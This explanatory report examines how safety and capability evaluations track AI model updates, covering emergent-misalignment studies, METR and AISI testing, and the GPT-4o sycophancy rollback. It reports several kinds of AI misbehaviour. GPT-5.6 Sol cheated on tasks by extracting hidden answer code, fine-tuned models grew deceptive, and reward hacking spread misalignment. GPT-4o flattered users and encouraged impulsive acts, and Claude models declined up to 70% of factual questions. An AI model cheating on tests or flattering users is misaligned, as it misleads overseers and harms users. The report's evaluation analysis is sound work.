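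Other researchers are less optimistic about stopping training early. Betley and colleagues followed a 32-billion-parameter coding model through training and concluded that stopping early would not be a simple fix. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found no strong run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein may also have missed small losses at the checkpoints they counted as safe. For the medical data, stopping early never preserved alignment without losing more than a tenth of task performance.

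Some experiments may make repairing a misaligned model look easier than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a single model, Qwen2.5-14B, alternately on risky and sound financial advice. About 40 examples of sound advice seemed to realign it, and a second round of risky advice did not misalign it again. The repair lasted largely because the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice did misalign the model again.

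### What happens between real releases

Fine-tuning experiments isolate the cause of a change in safety behaviour, but the training is artificial. Comparisons of successive releases show how the models that developers actually shipped differ, although outsiders can't tell which change in training was responsible.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested nine pairs of older and newer models on the same 40 scenarios, using four AI judges. The newer model misbehaved less often in five pairs and more often in four. The only two statistically significant changes were increases of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. In three other pairs, the newer model caused less severe harm but did not misbehave significantly less often.

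*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) covers eight releases from four model families. Attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models (up 8% and 10%) and less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models (down 7% and 5%). The GPT figure combines an 18% rise for attacks that included images with a 4% fall for text-only attacks, so a developer that retested GPT only with text would have reported an improvement.

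Safety can also worsen for a while between model generations. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that automated attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. With only three runs per model, the study presents this as a direction, not an established difference. Harmful attacks discovered on one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, so replaying old attacks can make a new model look safer than it is, as with OpenAI's jailbreak prompts. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found that the security of code generated by three model families had improved between their first and newest versions, but had worsened in between.

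The long-run trend is more favourable. Across 72 models in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), newer releases tended to have lower violation rates (rank correlation −0.61), though an individual update could still have a higher rate than the version before it.

Users can infer little about a particular version from its developer's name. In simulated business dealings between AI agents, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that misalignment rates varied more than four times as much between versions of the same family as between families. Part of that spread is probably noise, because some models had as few as 21 messages. With 21 independent messages and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, close to the typical spread of 10 points within a family.

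### Whether a short test predicts a full one

Abridged evaluations rely on a few tests to show whether the others are needed. Domingues and colleagues checked this for emergent misalignment by giving all 104 fine-tuned models both the original eight questions and their own long test. The short test ranked models well by the overall size of the change, with a correlation of 0.84. Extending it to 56 questions raised the correlation to 0.90.

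The short, eight-question test was much worse at showing what had changed. When two models had identical scores on it, their largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28 on the Δ scale, about four times the measurement noise. The test most often missed differences in deception. Training on one set of flawed mathematics answers produced an average score of zero across the eight models on the short test, but deception rose by 0.31 on the long one. Even training on insecure code produced a score of zero on the short test, although discrimination rose by 0.18.

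A developer that tests an update only for refusals could miss harmful behaviour in response to other requests. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Rao and colleagues saw no strong signal on StrongREJECT, the jailbreak test that Anthropic left out for Claude Opus 4.1, even though their model was giving harmful answers to innocent questions.

Two studies of general benchmarks show roughly how well testing shortcuts can work. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that small, carefully chosen subsets of a knowledge test predicted how models would compare on new questions almost as well as on the questions the subsets were drawn from. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was below 15% for 35 of 49 benchmarks. That may be enough to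 decide which test to run next, but a 15% error on a score of 90 is 13.5 points, nine times the 1.5-point improvement in harmless responses from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1.

### How far this applies to developers' updates

Most of these experiments omit steps that a developer would normally take. Betley and colleagues trained only on flawed code, whereas a developer mixes many kinds of data, includes safety training and tests checkpoints. The researchers cite a study in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure. A commercial update is unlikely to contain such a high proportion of bad data by accident.

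Other differences increase the risk for developers. Their models are large, and larger models were more susceptible in both Betley's results and Schreiber and Goldstein's. Developers also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which can lead to reward hacking even if nobody writes a bad example. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which reward hacking, including in production training, led to broader misalignment. They also cite work in which common remedies hid the misalignment from standard tests, but it reappeared in particular contexts, so later safety training does not fully solve the problem.

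The experiments are good evidence that a short training run can greatly change a model's safety. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in April 2025 and then withdrew it, which confirms that an unwanted change in behaviour can reach the public. The experiments don't reliably show how often such changes happen, because researchers chose most of the datasets for the harm they cause, and the share of fine-tuned models that went wrong reflects that choice.

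The release comparisons come closer to showing how often updates make safety worse, but they cover only nine pairs. Two pairs showed clear deterioration, which would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 60%, even if the nine were a random sample. Many of these releases were also larger changes than an incremental update. For a useful estimate, developers would need to run the same tests before and after every update and publish all the results, including those that show no deterioration.

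## Outside evaluators and the versions they test

Outside evaluators already do some of this work. They can apply the same method to several versions of a model and to models from rival developers, and they don't sell the models they judge. METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, appear most often in recent system cards. Developers still do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Claude Opus 5 in-house.

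### Which versions they have tested

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human experts' working time) at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a log of the public models METR has measured. The table combines that log with system cards and the evaluators' reports.

| Release | Kind of release | Outside testing |
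|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Incremental update | METR: time horizon |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Coding model | METR: time horizon and risks from autonomy |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | New model | AISI: cyberattacks, on two checkpoints. METR: time horizon of an early version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Flagship | METR: time horizon |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8 | AISI: cyberattacks and alignment |
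| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August 2026 | Update under the same names | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagship | Apollo Research: deception. SecureBio: biology safeguards |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | Less capable relatives of Astra | None reported for dangerous capabilities |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Upgrade to Claude Opus 5 | METR and Frontier Design |

Outside evaluators test some updates. METR published an estimate for Claude Opus 4.1 the day after its release, although the government institutes did no new testing. But METR's log, whose latest entry dates from May 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate. METR has limited capacity, tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. Such a policy can easily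 miss cheaper models. For example, METR's report on GPT-5.6 covers Sol but not Terra or Luna.

METR's estimate for Opus 4.1 is useful because Anthropic's abridged tests had left the model's practical software skills uncertain. METR put the model's time horizon at 114 minutes, about a third longer than the 86 minutes for Opus 4. The 95% intervals are wide (56 to 215 minutes for Opus 4.1 and 44 to 144 for Opus 4), so this is only weak evidence of an improvement.

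Outside evaluators also carry over conclusions from earlier models. METR had found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models that escape control. When it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concluded that the model was a low-risk incremental improvement of this kind, with no critical changes to its architecture, training incentives or means of acting. METR also measured the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, so it didn't rely only on the model's similarity to earlier ones.

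### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

An outside result applies to the checkpoint that the evaluator received, which may not be the one people use. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a corporate network, called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

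Ten runs per checkpoint are too few to establish that the difference is real. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The 95% interval for the change in success rate extends from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60. AISI would need about 40 runs per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase from 30% to 60%.

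Results from a second simulation make it more likely that the improvement is real. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 runs, while the earlier one had failed to complete it. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new release. Neither simulation has active defenders, so the results don't show how the model would do against a well-protected network.

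The choice of checkpoint also affects comparisons between developers. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, the same as the earlier Mythos checkpoint and half the newer one's total. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, attributes some of the public disagreement about the two models to confusion between checkpoints. It distinguishes an "early" version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger "April" version, which Anthropic released to partners in its Project Glasswing. The Decoder also reports that partners received the newer checkpoint AISI tested. METR's log lists only the early version, so its estimate may understate the capability of the version those partners were using.

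### Breaks in METR's series

Outside evaluators change their tests too. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The table shows the effect on five models.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
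| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 minutes | Not re-estimated | – |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) | 320 minutes | +11% |

Opus 4.5's time horizon was about 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. Opus 4.1 was measured only on the old suite. Comparing that estimate with Opus 4's on the new suite gives a gain of 13%, less than half the gain when both estimates come from the old suite.

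METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It also switched to different testing software, which made a smaller difference. On the old tasks, the new software reduced Opus 4.5's estimate from 289 minutes to 270 but increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. These shifts are well within the intervals, but they are as large as the gains someone might expect from an incremental update.

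Two months later, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve that relates task length to success. The correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. A full 20% cut would lower Opus 4.5's time horizon from 320 minutes to 256, below its original estimate, although the model had not changed.

Even a stable series would need careful reading. One of the original METR paper's main authors wrote in a note (METR, 2026) that many people overstate the precision of time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated them for 26 models with a more flexible method. He found that AI models find 2-minute and 30-minute tasks almost equally hard, but that difficulty rises steadily with length for longer tasks. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from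 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Two updates that each double a model's time horizon may represent very different amounts of progress.

METR has since changed its tests again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks are closer to real research than automatically scored coding problems, but they bring back the problem that graders' standards may change between versions.

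### How to count cheating

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended mainly on a scoring rule. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It calculated the time horizon in three ways.

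| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these estimates robust. It still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, but it based this partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, Sol's developer, and partly on the long-term trend.

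The usual rule also complicates comparisons between updates. If a later version of Sol had the same skills but cheated less, it might solve some of those tasks honestly, and its time horizon would rise. Someone who saw only the two estimates would mistake better behaviour for greater capability. METR adds that its prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a revised suite could also change the estimate even if the model's skills stayed the same.

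### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal alignment tests on each other's models and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company compared the other's models with its own on the same tests, and both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the testing.

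The two companies used different tests, so agreement between their reports is only a loose replication. Each had developed its tests largely on its own models and knew better how to get good results from those models than from the other company's. OpenAI cautioned that it was not aiming for exact comparisons, for this reason and because the companies had different access to the models.

On OpenAI's tests of factual errors, which the models took without web search, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often and gave more wrong answers. Claude therefore ranks higher if the score counts only errors, but OpenAI's models rank higher if it counts correct answers. The exercise did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which were already out when the reports appeared.

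### Time, cost and access

A time-horizon evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks. METR first learns how the model behaves and chooses suitable software. It then runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and people review any run that looks like cheating. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-6 Luna in 37 days, so testing a version could have taken METR most of the time before the next one came out.

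The cyber simulations take a lot of computing. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run, so ten runs can use a billion. Reliably distinguishing the two Mythos checkpoints takes 40 runs of each, which could use four billion tokens per checkpoint.

Evaluators also need versions of the model that the public can't use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version as well as the final one, and access to the model's unedited chain of thought. Without the railfree version, refusals could make a capable model look weak. Tests of safeguards need the safeguards on, so SecureBio tested Astra that way. If a developer gives an evaluator only one of these set-ups for an update, either the capability result or the safeguard result will be out of date.

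Confidentiality agreements can limit what an evaluator publishes. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on private information. METR therefore advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Embedded evaluators and common tests

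Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint shortly before release is too late. A model can cause harm while the developer uses it internally, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. It has an interest in the proposal because it is preparing to take on this role. Still, the argument fits incremental updates well, because an evaluator who can see the training could check a developer's claim that an update is small, which outsiders can't do from a system card.

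Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The team has six people and can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the arrangement has three levels. METR is the only evaluator at the top level, while SecureBio does narrower reviews at the lowest and needs permission to publish. OpenAI has promised a similar scheme.

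An earlier METR review shows some of what deeper access can provide. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research, and its report covers three unreleased models that completed training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders thus learned of models that had no system cards. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Outsiders therefore had to take this important part of the analysis on trust.

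Embedded evaluators' scores may not be comparable, because each evaluator may use different tests at each company. METR now uses Inspect, an open-source framework that AISI developed. Sharing software is a modest step towards common tests, but the two organisations still choose their own tasks and limits.

AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task in its suite of short cyber tasks. It keeps this limit fixed so that it can compare models over time, even though recent models would do better with more tokens. The suite is nearly saturated despite the limit. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the suite's six longest tasks, so AISI is developing harder tests.

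Any common test will need replacing in the same way, and evaluators can compare old results with new ones only by re-running earlier models on the replacement. METR could not do this for every model in its series, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Developers could help by keeping retired versions accessible to evaluators, including minor updates that had no system card of their own.

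## What live use revealed after updates

People use a released model in ways that neither developers nor outside evaluators fully anticipate, so an update can pass its tests and still go wrong in use. The best-documented example is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI first explained what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then published details of the training and testing on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

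### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. Each update combined many small training changes that staff had first tested separately. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

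One change added a reward signal to the model's reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal can favour agreement over accuracy. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

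The update did well on most checks before release, and offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the release process.

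OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. Users with the new version seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on it, so the test was a poor check for this fault.

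Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

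### What OpenAI promised and what it later published

OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes run an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before launch.
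- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The sycophancy evaluation appeared three months later in the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI reported that the score, where lower is better, fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. Early online measurements showed fairly similar drops of 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced both that score and the published results, the published results could miss kinds of flattery that the grader doesn't detect.

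OpenAI published no sycophancy score in its October and November 2025 addenda, and the contents pages of its May and August 2026 cards for chat models list no section on sycophancy. The company may still run the test privately, but outsiders can't use these documents to check whether the fault that led to the promise has returned.

OpenAI's record on its other promises is mixed. It added emotional reliance to its standard tests in October 2025, and it has described declines in safety scores quite openly in later cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing the model. This resembles the alpha phase, but partners testing a model for their own work may not notice how it behaves in personal conversations. OpenAI hasn't published how large a decline in behaviour would block a launch, so outsiders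 can't tell whether it has kept its most important promise.

### Three measurements of the October 2025 update

When OpenAI updated ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress, it claimed to have reduced poor responses by 65–80%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) bases the range on live traffic and also gives results from automated tests and clinicians' ratings. The fourth column of the table converts the automated scores into a reduction in failures.

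| Area | Live traffic: fall in poor responses | Automated test: good responses, before and after | Automated test: fall in failures | Clinicians: fall in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 27%, 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77%, 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50%, 97% | 94% | 42% |

All three methods showed an improvement in every area, which is good evidence that the update helped, but the size of the improvement varied by method. In two areas, the automated tests showed a much larger improvement than live traffic did, perhaps because those tests focus on known weaknesses.

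The clinicians' figures are the smallest, but the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, whereas the other two methods compared it with the previous version of GPT-5. heise's *ChatGPT*, a German news report, called the reason for the different baseline unclear. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a response was acceptable. The live self-harm figure reflects additional safeguards as well as the new model, so the model alone may have improved by less than 65%.

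OpenAI published different scores for the same models 16 days apart. For emotional reliance, OpenAI gave the August version of GPT-5 Instant 0.507 in the October addendum and 0.688 in the later GPT-5.1 addendum. The October version's score rose only from 0.976 to 0.986. In both sets of scores, the October version had about 95% fewer failures than the August version, so the relative improvement was much more stable than the August version's score.

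### When offline and online results disagree

The GPT-5.1 addendum also lets readers directly compare offline tests with early A/B tests. The table compares GPT-5.1 Instant with the October version of GPT-5 Instant, and GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5 Thinking. Higher offline scores are better. OpenAI described the online results in words, without publishing rates.

| Model and area | Offline score, old and new | Online result | Statistical confidence |
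|---|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | 0.944, 0.883 | Slightly better | Low |
| Instant, emotional reliance | 0.986, 0.945 | Worse | Low |
| Instant, self-harm intent | 0.893, 0.909 | No change for self-harm overall | Low |
| Thinking, mental health | 0.466, 0.684 | Slightly better | Low |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | 0.812, 0.785 | Better | High |
| Thinking, self-harm intent | 0.959, 0.958 | Better for self-harm overall | Low |

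The only high-confidence online result contradicts the offline test, which showed a small decline. For Instant's mental health responses, the offline failure rate roughly doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%, while the online measurement showed a slight improvement that OpenAI itself considered uncertain. That improvement is weak grounds for dismissing the offline result.

Offline and online results differed more sharply in the August 2026 update. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 3.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant's June version to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments and released the model. It had reported a similar mismatch, with smaller declines, for GPT-5.5 Instant in May. OpenAI said then that it would investigate the mismatch, and it repeated the promise in August without reporting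 any findings from the first investigation.

As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to favourable evidence from live users than to an unfavourable result from testers. The 2026 decision had a better basis because OpenAI looked for harmful responses, whereas in 2025 it relied on whether users liked the model.

### Why both results can be right

Offline tests concentrate on difficult cases. For GPT-5.1, many of the test conversations were very long and already contained bad replies from earlier models. A model can get worse at such cases while improving on ordinary ones. Suppose 1% of conversations about self-harm are as difficult as those in the August simulation, and the failure rate in the other 99% drops from 1% to 0.9%. The overall failure rate then falls from 1.02% to 0.99%, even though failures in the hardest conversations triple. An online average would not show that the update is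 worse for people in those conversations.

Online tests can also miss changes because the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If 2% of the replies to those messages were poor, that would be one poor reply per 100,000 messages overall. An A/B test would need roughly 750,000 messages in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a tripling of that rate, and about 8 million in each to detect a 50% increase. ChatGPT has enough traffic for such tests, but OpenAI hasn't published how many messages it examined.

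Automated graders add another source of error. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 100 in a million. A detector that caught 90 of those and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of the flagged messages would show those signs. With so many false alarms, evaluators could easily miss a real change in how the model treats people in crisis. Offline tests avoid this problem because their designers choose the conversations in advance, but they still depend on a grader to judge the replies.

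ChatGPT's filters, which the offline tests leave out, may explain part of the August difference by catching some of the additional bad replies. That would reassure ChatGPT users, but the model itself would still have become worse.

OpenAI tries to measure how a new model will behave in ordinary use before release by replaying past ChatGPT conversations with it. For the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the replay and the tests on hard prompts each pointed to a problem that the other did not. Sol's score for sexual content on hard prompts was almost the same as GPT-5.5's (0.948 compared with 0.944), but the replay predicted a 40% rise in violations. Sol did clearly worse on hard prompts about gore, but the replay showed significant changes only for sexual content and mental health.

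The replay's forecasts can also be wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened after release. For categories in which the live rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the replay was more accurate than hard-prompt tests in all four possible comparisons. For smaller changes, it was more accurate in two of five. In six of the nine categories with small changes, it also did worse than assuming no change. The method is therefore more useful for detecting large shifts than for measuring the small ones that a developer would expect from an incremental update.

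### What outsiders can't check

Outsiders can repeat some offline tests if the developer publishes the prompts, but they can't repeat an A/B test on private conversations. For the August update, OpenAI gave no online failure rate, sample size, duration or margin of error, so readers can't tell whether "no increase" means the test ruled out even a small rise or was too small to detect a large one. The October 2025 percentages have no margins of error either, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

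Even the developer may be unable to check its own forecasts. OpenAI changed its replay software so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that it couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 predictions with what later happened. The GPT-5.6 replay also left out conversations with images or audio, and covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. People who discuss a crisis may be less willing to share their data, so the replay may underrepresent them.

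A developer could make its online claims much easier to assess, without publishing any conversations, by reporting the number of messages examined, the number flagged, the range of changes that the data rule out, and how often human reviewers agree with the grader.

### When monitoring can replace testing

A developer could argue for releasing a small update gradually, watching for problems and withdrawing it if necessary, rather than spending weeks on tests that may miss the fault anyway. The GPT-4o episode partly supports this. Sycophancy was frequent, users recognised it, and OpenAI could restore the old model within about a day. OpenAI concluded that evaluations will never catch everything and that real use helps reveal subtle changes in tone or style. For faults of this kind, a gradual release that can be quickly reversed can be more useful than another set of prepared questions.

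But the gradual release of the GPT-4o update did not work as a safeguard. OpenAI should have noticed the problem early, in the A/B test, but the model passed. OpenAI recognised the fault only after the update had reached everyone, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A staged release protects people only if the developer measures the right thing at each stage and waits long enough for the results.

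Rare harms are harder to catch with A/B tests. If a test with a million users produced no case of some serious harm, the true rate could still be about three in a million, which would be 1,500 people among 500 million users. A hard offline test can reveal such a weakness with far fewer conversations because it focuses on conditions in which the model is likely to fail.

Monitoring is also poor at detecting harm that builds up slowly. In its work on recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI notes that warning signs can be subtle, spread across many messages and clear only over time. Someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot over several months may rate every answer highly. Such cases may reach the public through other channels, long after the update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on sycophancy appeared three months after the GPT-4o rollback, in response to an article about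 people sent "spiraling" by a chatbot's answers. Lawsuits are another channel, but a very slow one. OpenAI has reported that a court combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, though the claims in those cases are allegations.

A rollback restores the old model but does not undo what people did on the new one's advice. Someone ChatGPT praised for stopping their medication may already have become ill. This is a good reason to test for seriously harmful responses before release, even if they are rare.

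The argument for monitoring is weakest for help with weapons or cyberattacks. A random A/B test will include few capable attackers, and those who succeed have no reason to report it. Monitoring can still detect suspicious accounts and stop some attacks, but the developer needs capability evaluations to decide how strict the monitoring should be. Ordinary chats also wouldn't show whether an update had made a model better at speeding up AI research. For models that anyone can download, such as gpt-oss-120b, the developer can't monitor most use or withdraw copies people already have.
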